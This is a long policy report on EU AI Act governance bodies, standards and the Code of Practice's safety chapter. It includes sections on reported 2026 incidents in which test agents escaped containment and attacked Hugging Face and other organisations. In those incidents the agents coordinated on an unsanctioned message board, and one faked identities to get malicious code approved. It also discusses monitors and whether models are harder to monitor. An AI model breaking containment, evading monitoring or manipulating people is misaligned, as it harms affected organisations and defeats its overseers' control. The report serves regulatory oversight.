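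The researcher may hear nothing during all this, because panel members must not disclose confidential information from their work and the Commission can dismiss those who do. Under the July 2026 rules, people who voluntarily give the Commission documents agree that the company may get access to them if the case leads to proceedings, normally through its outside lawyers and experts. The researcher should therefore mark the dangerous parts as confidential from the start.

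### Who controls the evidence

The AI Office decides whether the panel gets a provider's data and what to do with the panel's alerts, so a panel that thought the office was too lenient with a company would depend on the office for evidence. The office also runs the panel's Secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, another part of the Commission. The Secretariat proposes the panel's rules of procedure, has to agree to them, and checks members for conflicts of interest. One member, Alessandro Abate, is also Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

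Some of these limits have good reasons. A provider's files can include details of its security, and a leak could help someone steal the model. Files are harder to protect when shared among sixty people across Europe and beyond, most of them at universities, than when kept in one office. Panel members must keep information confidential even after they leave, but the regulation does not stop them from joining a rival company.

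An alert can also hurt a provider before anyone has tested the claim, since customers and investors may react to the news. The Commission said it required a majority because of the possible implications for providers. It also has to defend any fine in court, so it has good reason to check the evidence before it acts.

In November 2024, the Future of Life Institute objected to the Commission's draft plan to require a qualified majority for alerts. It argued that this bar was too high because an alert does not automatically change a model's status. ICCL asked for a deadline for the AI Office to process the panel's requests, since the draft had none. The Commission accepted both points. ICCL also asked the Commission to delete the references to trade secrets from the rules on data requests, arguing that members already had a duty of secrecy, but the Commission kept the references.

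ICCL's argument is persuasive as a case for giving the rapporteur and contributors access, since they already have to satisfy the office that they can protect the documents. It would be less persuasive for all 60 members.

The panel can often send an alert without the provider's data, because outsiders can test for dangerous capabilities in any model they can use. The limits matter more when the evidence exists only inside a company, as with weak protection of model weights or an AI agent that disabled its monitoring during internal use. The panel cannot easily send an alert in such cases, because it has to rely on what companies disclose, on leaks or on the AI Office's consent.

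The weakest part of the design is how the office can close an alert. It must give reasons when it refuses a data request or a national authority's request for help, but it need not do so when it closes an alert. It has to inform the AI Board only if it intends to act. An alert that 31 experts supported could therefore end without an explanation and without any national government hearing of it. A short written statement of reasons to the panel and the Board would fix this without exposing trade secrets.

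### What the public can see

The Secretariat must publish the panel's rules of procedure, its opinions and recommendations, and the participants and conclusions of its hearings. It can withhold an opinion or recommendation if publication would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is vague and could cover much advice on cyberattacks or weapons. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, listed no rules of procedure or opinions.

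The list of documents to publish includes neither alerts nor the AI Office's decisions on them. The Future of Life Institute had asked for the alerts to be published without the names of the model and its provider, along with a summary of each decision. ICCL had asked the Commission to publish its reasons for granting or refusing the panel's requests. Without publication, outsiders may learn of an alert only if the Commission takes public action against a model.

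In its 2025 call for experts, the European Commission promised to withhold documents only to protect the interests listed in Article 4 of Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents. Under that law, any EU citizen or resident can ask for a copy of an alert. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing it.

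## The panel's response to the 2026 loss-of-control incidents

The Scientific Panel was about six weeks old when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. As of early December 2026, the panel's only known contribution to the EU's response was a set of questions, which the AI Office used in requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The incidents

In mid-July, agents built on two OpenAI models left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity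 tests, and by September it had reported a fourth case. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* traces the first three cases to a configuration error at a testing partner, which gave the models real internet access when they should have been in a simulation. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems. METR gave an outside account of the OpenAI attack, but the facts about Anthropic and Google come mainly from the companies' own reports.

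OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July incidents before they told the public. An official quoted in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally. But earlier, in May, OpenAI models under test had interacted with RubyGems, a site where programmers share code, and Soares writes that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required, as the Commission has admitted. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), agents apparently used RubyGems to communicate before the attack on Hugging Face, so a prompt report might have given regulators some warning.

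### The August requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in the last week of August, very probably on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, gives the same date, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, was already reporting the requests on 26 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which was a Saturday. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the mistake.

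More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests for information, but according to Mondaq that figure covers only the requests about training content. The Commission did not publish a list of the companies that received the safety requests. On 9 October, Virkkunen confirmed in an interview for dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, among others.

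The safety questions were general. Virkkunen later said, in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, that the office had asked what safeguards the largest companies had, how they used external experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler thought they were less simple than the title suggested.

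The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* shows that the panel had held its first meeting by then. The Commission has not credited the panel with any part in the August letters.

### The special meeting of 9 October

The Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October, 12 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission says the meeting covered the loss-of-control incidents, the monitorability of models (how well people can follow what a model is doing and why) and recursive self-improvement. Virkkunen attended, and the Italian news site Punto Informatico reports that she spoke about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. The discussion therefore covered more than the two companies that later received questions.

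In the dpa interview, Virkkunen said the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity, but advanced models might later help someone develop biological weapons. She also said a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Two days after the meeting, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that she had mentioned both using the panel's recommendations and giving companies guidance on how to evaluate their models and how long the evaluations should take.

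At an industry summit in Dublin on 14 October, she again raised the subject of time, complaining that companies were not spending enough of it, or enough resources, on testing because global competition was so intense (The Straits Times, *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*). How much testing is enough is partly a scientific question, which the panel could answer better than a commissioner.

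### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

After the special meeting, panel members contributed questions to new requests about the incidents themselves. According to the European Commission, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment and about any effects on the EU. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment and their safety and security practices as a result.

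According to a report by the journalist Maximilian Henning, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Monitorability had been on the panel's agenda on 9 October, so a member may well have suggested this question. But the AI Office could also have chosen the topic for both the agenda and the question, and the Commission has not said which questions came from the panel.

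Virkkunen explained the new requests to four journalists in Lisbon. She said that companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture of how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. That limits what any questionnaire can achieve, because a company cannot report a breach that its monitoring missed.

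Accounts of when the office sent these questions differ. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that they were sent the previous Friday, 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, says the Commission approached both companies in October. Punto Informatico also connects a request about the incidents with the October meeting and says the office followed the panel's advice, but it lists the subjects as security, external evaluation and monitoring, which were the subjects of the August letters.

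Virkkunen spoke on the record within days of the event, so 6 November is the better-supported date for the detailed questions. Bloomberg's sources may have meant an earlier approach. KultureGeek reports two requests to each company, which could have been sent in August and November, but a letter in October is also possible.

The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. If that date is right, the panel's 23 November meeting was a day before the replies. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission was still gathering information, which can end without a formal case, although Euronews had written of an EU investigation in October.

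### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

If the Commission opens a case, the companies will probably dispute whether the Act applied to their tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market". He thinks experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model before its release. A company could also argue that an agent in an internal test falls under the Act's exemption for research and development.

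The Commission has given two answers on when the Act applies to a model. It told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate a model's systemic risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase. The official said the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

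These answers are hard to reconcile. Under the first, the duties already apply during testing, because testing happens after pre-training starts. Under the second, they start only when the model escapes, which is too late to assess the risk of an escape. A company's lawyers could argue that the Commission was punishing it for neglecting a duty that did not yet exist. One way to reconcile the answers is to apply the first only to models that reach the market, whose providers must then show that they managed the risks from the start. The second would then apply to models that never reach the market.

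The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. KultureGeek cites Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from development. This argument is probably stronger than the official's, at least for a company that already sells such a model in the EU. Such a company clearly has duties under the Act, and the Commission can ask whether the tests were part of developing that model. The argument would not work for a developer with nothing on the EU market.

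Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs and lacks only political backing, resources and expertise. But Benifei described the power to restrict or recall as applying to models "placed on the EU market", which does not settle the disputed case. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin doubted that market restrictions would prevent further incidents, because a provider can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit wanted regulators to clarify which safeguards they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

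The July attack also happened before the Commission could fine model providers. The providers' duties already applied, but OpenAI's lawyers may object to a fine for earlier conduct.

#### The technical facts that matter

Under the official's test, the Commission first has to establish which model was involved. The agents may have run on a version that EU customers could already use, on an unreleased version from the same pre-training run, or on a separate prototype. According to etailment, the Commission would not say in September which versions were involved or whether they were available in the EU. The release date also matters, because older models have until August 2027 to comply.

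How the model got out also matters. KultureGeek reports that OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw in internal software, so they crossed a barrier meant to contain them. The Claude models had an internet connection that the testers had left open by mistake. A lawyer could argue that these models never left their test environment, because it included the internet. Network logs and configuration records could show what the barrier was and whether a model broke it.

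The Commission also needs evidence of an effect on the EU market. Developers worldwide use Hugging Face, so an effect on European users is plausible, and Punto Informatico writes that agents also attacked European sites. To prove an effect, investigators would have to find out whose data the agents read or changed, where the affected companies operate and what the disruption cost them. This would be harder to show for an attack on a server in Frankfurt that only American customers use than for an attack on a server in Virginia that holds European customers' data.

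Gori also compared the Act with the EU's Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product involuntarily. He asked whether that argument is enough or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the loss. If they should, the Commission will need to know what precautions were normal in mid-2026 and whether they would have stopped the agents. Researchers can help by running similar agents in environments with different safeguards and recording which safeguards fail.

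### How much influence the panel had

The panel helped decide what the AI Office asked two companies, but the office made the final decision. The Commission says only that members "contributed questions", which suggests that they added to the office's own requests and did not use the panel's formal procedure. That procedure would normally let a rapporteur and two contributors read the answers. The Commission has not said whether any panel member will read the two companies' answers.

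The Commission's accounts of the October and November meetings do not mention any opinion, recommendation or qualified alert on the incidents, and no such document was public by early December. The recommendations Arab 48 mentioned may have been advice that members gave in the meeting. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI did produce a brief on the same incidents.

The panel may still have sent an alert, because alerts can stay confidential. But it would have changed little, since an alert only makes the AI Office decide whether to use its powers, and the office was already using them before the October meeting.

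Contributing questions still has some value, because a company can decline to answer an academic's email but risks a fine if it misleads the Commission. The request for information on every containment breach could also reveal cases like the one at RubyGems. But four weeks passed between the special meeting and 6 November, and the replies came more than four months after the attack.

A researcher who wants to help with the next request could suggest a precise question to a panel member, such as how many minutes passed between an agent's first unauthorised connection and a person noticing it. The company would then have to give a number or admit that it has none, whereas it could answer "Was your monitoring adequate?" with a reassuring paragraph.

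### What evidence the panel could use next

At the meeting of 23 November, the AI Office told members about its enforcement actions and the priorities for which it needed scientific advice, and invited them to propose topics of their own. In the afternoon, members discussed the scope of initial work in five areas, which largely match the systemic risks the Commission listed, as reported in AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The scope was still open, so researchers could suggest questions to members as well as send them results.

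The panel could use evaluation results that include the runs in which nothing went wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave such figures for its own incident in July. Wright reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its cyber safety filters, took two. Without the number of runs, the panel cannot tell whether a newer model with fewer incidents is safer or was tested less. Researchers could also measure how long testing must continue before new kinds of failure stop appearing, which would help with Virkkunen's guidance on testing time.

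There is demand for this work. One lot in a European Commission call for tenders covers the safety and security of AI agents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has also called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. That cooperation will be easier if they count failures in the same way.

For **cyber risk**, the summer's incidents suggest two experiments. Anthropic said its models had used fairly simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so the panel needs to know how the same agents perform against well-defended networks. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which testing one agent at a time might not have predicted. A team could run the same task with one, ten and a hundred agents and measure whether larger groups get further or merely try more often.

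**Harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks** are relevant to the summer's hacks because, in the British incident, an agent created fake identities and tried to persuade a real developer to approve malicious code. Researchers could study this area with randomised trials that measure what people do, such as whether they approve a request or hand over a password, as well as whether they find a message convincing. The trials should cover several EU languages, since safeguards that work in English may not work as well in Latvian or Greek.

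**Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks** need controlled studies with harmless substitutes. A single study soon becomes outdated, so repeating the same experiment on each new generation of models would help. The AI Office could then see whether the help a novice gets is growing, and how fast. Researchers should report each type of weapon separately, because a model that is useful for growing a virus may be no help with nuclear material.

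The most useful evidence on loss of control would be about monitoring. Researchers can plant known misbehaviour in an agent's work and record how often a monitor catches it, how quickly, and how often the monitor raises a false alarm. Repeating this with successive models can test the reports that newer ones are harder to monitor. Companies could supply detection times from real incidents. The British institute's security team noticed its agents from traffic leaving the network and contained the incident within about an hour.

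## The Advisory Forum

Employees of AI developers cannot serve on the Scientific Panel, but the companies themselves can join the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board on the whole AI Act. Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the members. Trade associations, research institutes, small companies and civil society groups are also members. The Forum cannot send alerts about models, but the Commission must consult it when preparing a request for technical standards. A standard can affect every company that sells the type of product it covers.

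### What Article 67 provides

The European Commission's text of Article 67 requires the forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial group, small or medium-sized companies and larger ones. The Commission chooses the members from stakeholders with recognised expertise in AI. Members can serve a second two-year term.

The forum has five permanent members: the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), its cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the standardisation organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. According to FRA (2026), the 174 appointed members are in addition to these five, for a total of 179. Canada's National Research Council attends as an observer.

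The Forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report on its activities. It can set up subgroups on specific questions and invite outside experts to its meetings, so a researcher can present a finding there without being a member. It can also write opinions, recommendations and other contributions "at the request of the Board or the Commission". Read literally, this means the Forum cannot issue a formal opinion on a danger that neither body has asked about. The annual report is probably the best place to raise such a danger, because Article 67 does not restrict the report's content. The article does not oblige the Commission to follow the Forum's advice or reply to it.

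### Speaking for an organisation

Forum members generally speak for an organisation. Open Future (2026), for example, announced Zuzanna Warso as its representative. Lukáš Benzl, who chairs the Czech AI association, said he would represent its members and the Czech AI sector. EcoVadis (2026), which rates companies on sustainability, said it would represent the interests of "sustainable supply chain transparency". The European Commission calls the Forum's expertise "independent", but that word fits the Scientific Panel better. The Commission appoints panel experts in a personal capacity and does not let them delegate their work (European Commission, 2025).

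Forum members with a stake in the outcome can still supply good evidence. A developer's representative knows how many weeks a safety test took and which parts the company's engineers could not automate, but is a poor judge of whether the test is strict enough, since the company would have to pay for a stricter one. A disability organisation can describe how an automated benefits system fails its members, but may need a researcher's help to show how often. An expert on the Scientific Panel has less first-hand knowledge of the test or the benefits system, but can assess the evidence on both without having to defend an employer's position.

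Safety researchers who work for a developer can take part only through the Forum, and would presumably need their employer's consent to present internal results. Other researchers need a member willing to raise their work. They would benefit from approaching members with opposing interests, because a test backed by both a developer and a consumer group is harder to dismiss as lobbying.

### Who has the seats

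Applications closed on 14 September 2025, and members are unpaid, according to ECTP's *Call for applications to join the Advisory Forum under the AI Act* (2025). More than 700 organisations applied, and fewer than one in four got a seat. The European Commission said it had also sought a balance of genders and countries, and specialists in general-purpose AI, AI literacy and the sectors the Act covers.

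The Commission lists the members in its public Register of Commission Expert Groups, but its announcements give no totals by type. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has a seat, counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit. The other 138 come from companies, universities and elsewhere. ECNL concluded that only a fifth of the seats had gone to groups working for rights and the public interest.

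Article 67 requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, but the count of 36 registered non-profits is too rough a measure to show whether the Commission achieved it. The count may overstate the number of public-interest groups, because trade associations are often non-profit in legal form even though they represent companies. It can also miss universities and public research institutes, which are non-commercial even if they are not registered as non-profits.

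Neither the Commission's announcements nor ECNL's article gives the number of members who work on technical AI safety. Counting organisations would exaggerate it, because a company with a large safety team may send a lawyer. ECNL, Open Future, the Austrian research institute AIT (2026) and the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2026) announced their representatives, and none described theirs as a technical safety researcher. Four announcements are a small sample, but they suggest that researchers should be ready to explain their results to someone from another field.

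### The first two meetings

The Forum held its first meeting online on 19 June 2026. It had no co-chairs or rules of procedure until its second meeting, in Brussels on 16 November (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*).

The members elected two co-chairs for two-year terms. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, who represents the non-commercial views, is deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group. Catarina Santos Nunes, who represents the commercial views, is chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells predictive analytics. The members also adopted rules of procedure, which cover how the Forum makes decisions.

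The meeting had opened with presentations from the AI Office, including an update on its enforcement work. Members also discussed recent developments in AI, including new capabilities, incidents and the use of AI to automate part of AI research and development. The enforcement briefing was delicate because two Forum members, OpenAI and Anthropic, were then answering the office's questions about their own incidents. The office presumably kept to general points.

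The Commission also presented topics on which it might ask for advice. Members split into groups to discuss either AI companions (chatbots designed for friendship or romance) or AI agents, and reported their conclusions to the full meeting. The Commission has not published those conclusions, and described the topics only as "possible work streams". As of early December, the Forum had not published an opinion.

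Uuk reports that the leaders of the Forum, the Scientific Panel and the AI Board discussed how their bodies could work together, at this meeting and at the Board's meeting two days later. Cooperation would be useful on agents, since the panel is already working on loss of control. The panel could advise on how to test whether an agent stays within its permissions, and Forum members could say what permissions companies actually give their agents. A researcher with results on agents should contact members now, while the AI Office is still deciding what to ask.

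### How a test becomes part of a standard

The Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, and a harmonised standard can specify how to test that. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for high-risk systems, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. ETSI, the third recognised organisation, mainly handles telecommunications.

A standard goes through five steps:

1. The Commission prepares a request that lists the legal requirements the standard must cover. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40*, it must consult the AI Board and stakeholders, including the Forum.
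2. Experts on the committee draft the text and try to reach consensus.
3. The national standards bodies invite public comments on the draft and later vote on it.
4. The Commission checks whether the text meets the Act's requirements.
5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow the standard gain a presumption of conformity.

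The first AI Act standard to complete these steps was EN 18286:2026, on quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The Commission announced it on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports, three years after its first request to the committee. The request also covers standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which offer more scope for methods from technical safety research.

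#### Why the standard can matter more than the paper

Suppose a researcher publishes a test showing that a recruitment tool ranks the same applicant differently when someone rewords the CV. The tool's provider can ignore the finding. But if the robustness standard includes the test, every provider that wants the presumption of conformity for robustness has to run it.

The researcher would need to add some details first. The European Commission's checklist for reviewing standards requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, according to its reply to a 2025 inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In this example, the standard would have to specify how many rewordings to try, who or what produces them, and how far an applicant's rank may move before the tool fails. Papers often leave out this pass mark because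 it isn't needed to show that a problem exists.

A bad test can do lasting harm, because once a tool passes it, the authorities have to show that the tool breaks the law anyway. Persuading the committee to drop a misleading benchmark can therefore be as useful as persuading it to adopt a good one.

#### Joining the committee

Researchers apply through their national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. The European Commission also points them to StandICT, an EU-funded programme that has paid over €7 million to more than 900 standards experts. The average of less than €8,000 each would help with travel but not replace a salary. StandICT's next call will focus on AI. People without time for committee work can comment during the public enquiry in the third step, or pass their results to a group that already takes part, such as the consumer organisation ANEC or Algorithm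 Audit.

Committee members may not circulate working documents outside the standards bodies, and they assign the exploitation rights in their contributions to CEN and CENELEC. They can still use their own material if this does not harm the joint work. A researcher who wants a method to stay freely available should publish it before submitting it. Seven Commission officials are registered with the committee as observers. They explain what the Act requires but do not draft or vote, so a researcher who convinces one of them still has to convince the other experts.

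#### The gap for general-purpose models

The standards under way cover only high-risk systems, so a method for measuring deception or dangerous biological knowledge in a general-purpose model has no obvious place in them. Article 40 also lets the Commission request standards for general-purpose models. If it does, the Forum will advise on what the request covers. Safety researchers could then be particularly useful by explaining to a Forum member which measurements are ready to standardise and which still change with every new generation of models.

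The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate work, and if it does not expect a suitable standard within a reasonable period. *Article 41* (European Commission) again requires it to consult the Forum. These specifications can cover general-purpose models, and following them also creates a presumption of conformity. A provider that does not follow them has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any for the time being.

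### Delay, size and unequal resources

The Commission appointed the Forum almost nine months after applications closed. ECNL complained that the Forum had therefore missed the work on guidelines for prohibited practices and high-risk systems, as well as the Digital Omnibus. The dates largely support this. The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Forum first met four days before that deadline. The Commission adopted its final guidelines on transparency on 20 July, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), and the Forum still had no rules of procedure on that date.

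Members could still respond to open consultations like anyone else. But in the April letter about the delay, which ECNL helped to organise, 35 organisations and researchers argued that separate consultations could not replace a forum where each group hears the others' positions (ECNL, 2026). In *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), EDRi warned that the lack of a clear timeline risked excluding the communities most affected by AI. The Omnibus limited some of the damage by postponing the high-risk rules, so the Forum can still advise on how to apply them.

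The Forum's size may be a more lasting problem. It has 174 member organisations. JTC 21 had 143 members at the start of 2025 and was slow to reach consensus. The Commission's Joint Research Centre found that even agreeing on the scope of new standards had tested the committee's decision-making and caused delays. The Forum has an easier task, because it only advises and could report a disagreement instead of resolving it. Still, its members are unlikely to agree on anything as specific as the failure rate at which an agent becomes unsafe. A subgroup of ten or fifteen could draft a position on that, if the full Forum lets it publish minority views.

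Companies can also afford to send more people. According to the April letter, civil society groups and many academics lack secure funding, and those without contacts in Brussels struggle to take part. Standards work is a good test of this concern because it takes years. Euronews (2025) reported that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four members each.

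The Commission gave the Ombudsman different figures, from a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. The two results may differ partly because a self-employed consultant can count as a consultancy in one and an independent in the other. This is difficult to check because the committee's membership list is not public and does not give the experts' employers. The Forum's members, by contrast, are listed in the Commission's public register.

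Corporate Europe Observatory wanted similar openness for the standards committee. The Commission replied that its rules for expert groups would not work there because experts must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that know the technology and have to apply the standards. This explains why developers need seats, but it is a weak reason for keeping their names secret. On 25 November 2026, in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

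Small organisations can have influence if they take on the work. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association, leads the JTC 21 working group on quality management, the subject of the first finished standard. One of the Forum's two co-chairs comes from an organisation that signed the April letter.

Affected groups and practitioners also know things that technical researchers don't. ALLAI's president, Catelijne Muller, argues that the problems raised by language models and agents require the experience of all stakeholders. For instance, a laboratory can measure how often an AI companion discourages a simulated user from ending a conversation. Groups such as the European Council of Autistic People, another signatory of the April letter, could say which conversations cause trouble for real users, and the laboratory could then simulate those.

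## How independent experts wrote the Code of Practice's safety chapter

The EU's AI standards do not yet cover general-purpose models, so most of the detail on how to test them is in the Code of Practice. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments and four appendices, detailed enough to suggest how many days an evaluator needs. Nine independent experts, several of them AI safety researchers, wrote the chapter between autumn 2024 and 10 July 2025, when the Commission published it. The published drafts show how three ideas from safety research became commitments for companies, and what the experts cut from or added to each idea.

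### Nine months of drafting

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024. It chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had expressed interest, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Nearly 1,000 people joined the online opening meeting on 30 September, including model developers, academics and members of civil society groups. A separate consultation drew almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission's *Kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place online*.

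Participants worked in four groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with risk assessment, technical safeguards and companies' internal governance. The nine chairs and vice-chairs of those three groups wrote the safety chapter.

Yoshua Bengio, who now sits on the Scientific Panel, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the one on risk assessment. Three vice-chairs also had technical backgrounds: Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford; Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped to set up the UK's AI Safety Institute; and Alexander Zacherl, who had worked there. Marta Ziosi, Daniel Privitera and Markus Anderljung came from AI governance research. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the governance group, is a former member of the European Parliament.

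The chairs produced a first draft in about six weeks. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 14 November, was an outline with boxes of open questions, such as who counts as an appropriate outside evaluator. Participants with relevant results could see where the drafters needed them, but had only two weeks to send them. The second draft followed on 19 December, with about four weeks for comments, and the third on 11 March 2025, with about three.

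The text became shorter as well as more precise. The third draft had 16 commitments for systemic-risk models, and the final version has ten. The drafters had also planned performance indicators to show whether a company was meeting each measure, but dropped them in the third draft.

Model developers attended separate workshops with the chairs in each round. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. The chairs aimed to finish by 1 May 2025 but finished ten weeks late, which left companies about three weeks to read the Code before their duties began on 2 August.

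### Loss of control becomes a named risk

For years, researchers had warned about losing control of AI without agreeing on what that meant. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the definitions in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from Apollo Research. Some definitions required an AI more intelligent than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's required only a "sufficiently capable machine". The definitions also differed on whether the loss of control had to be permanent.

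The first draft defined loss of control as "issues related to the inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models", which is nearly circular and gives a tester nothing to measure. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), defines it as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A tester can check each of these abilities by changing a model's instructions, retraining it or trying to switch it off, and recording whether it resists. The definition also lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication and power-seeking.

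The new wording covers more cases, because the model no longer has to be "powerful" or "autonomous". Stix and colleagues point out that it also doesn't imply the loss is permanent. By contrast, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired, describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control. The Code's broader definition is more useful to a regulator looking at the 2026 incidents, in which people did regain control, but it may also cover minor failures. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions will lead to false alarms, and suggest separating small, easily contained deviations from events that do great damage or are permanent.

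Loss of control is now one of four specified risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess. The others are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The Code's first draft treated the use of AI to automate AI research as a separate systemic risk, because it could greatly speed up AI development. The final text treats it only as a possible source of other risks. A company whose staff direct thousands of AI systems doing research therefore has to consider whether the staff could lose control of them, but has no explicit duty to assess the faster pace of progress as a separate risk.

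### Capability tiers and safeguards fixed in advance

Before a model becomes dangerous, its developer can decide which capabilities would require extra protection and what that protection would be. Anthropic published such a policy in 2023, and other companies followed. In their first draft, the chairs called this approach "if-then", meaning that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place.

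That draft asked companies to sort dangerous capabilities and tendencies into tiers of severity. At least one tier had to represent a level of risk that would be intolerable without safeguards. Companies also had to specify which safeguards each tier required.

The final Code keeps this structure. For each specified risk, a company defines measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. For example, a model might reach the next tier for biological risk if it enables a novice to complete a laboratory procedure that novices with only a search engine cannot. The company has to describe in advance the safeguards it would need at that tier and estimate when one of its models will reach it.

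The drafters tightened the rule on when a company must stop. In the first draft, a company that had reached its own stopping point could still go ahead if it presented a cost-benefit analysis. Under the final text, it can proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model or safeguards fail. Otherwise it must add protections and reassess the model, and keep it off the market if necessary.

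The experts relaxed the reporting rules, however, between the first draft and the final Code. Under the first draft, a company would have sent the AI Office its safety report before deciding to release a model. Under the final Code, the report is due by the time of release, and a company acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The first draft also asked companies to publish the full documents with sensitive parts removed. The final Code asks them to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

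The Code's largest gap is its lack of common tiers. The chairs had asked participants whether a standard was emerging, but they left each company to define and justify its own tiers. Two companies could therefore get the same result on the same test and reach opposite conclusions about whether their models are safe to release. A well-supported proposal for a shared biological or cyber tier would be valuable for the next version.

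### Outside evaluators

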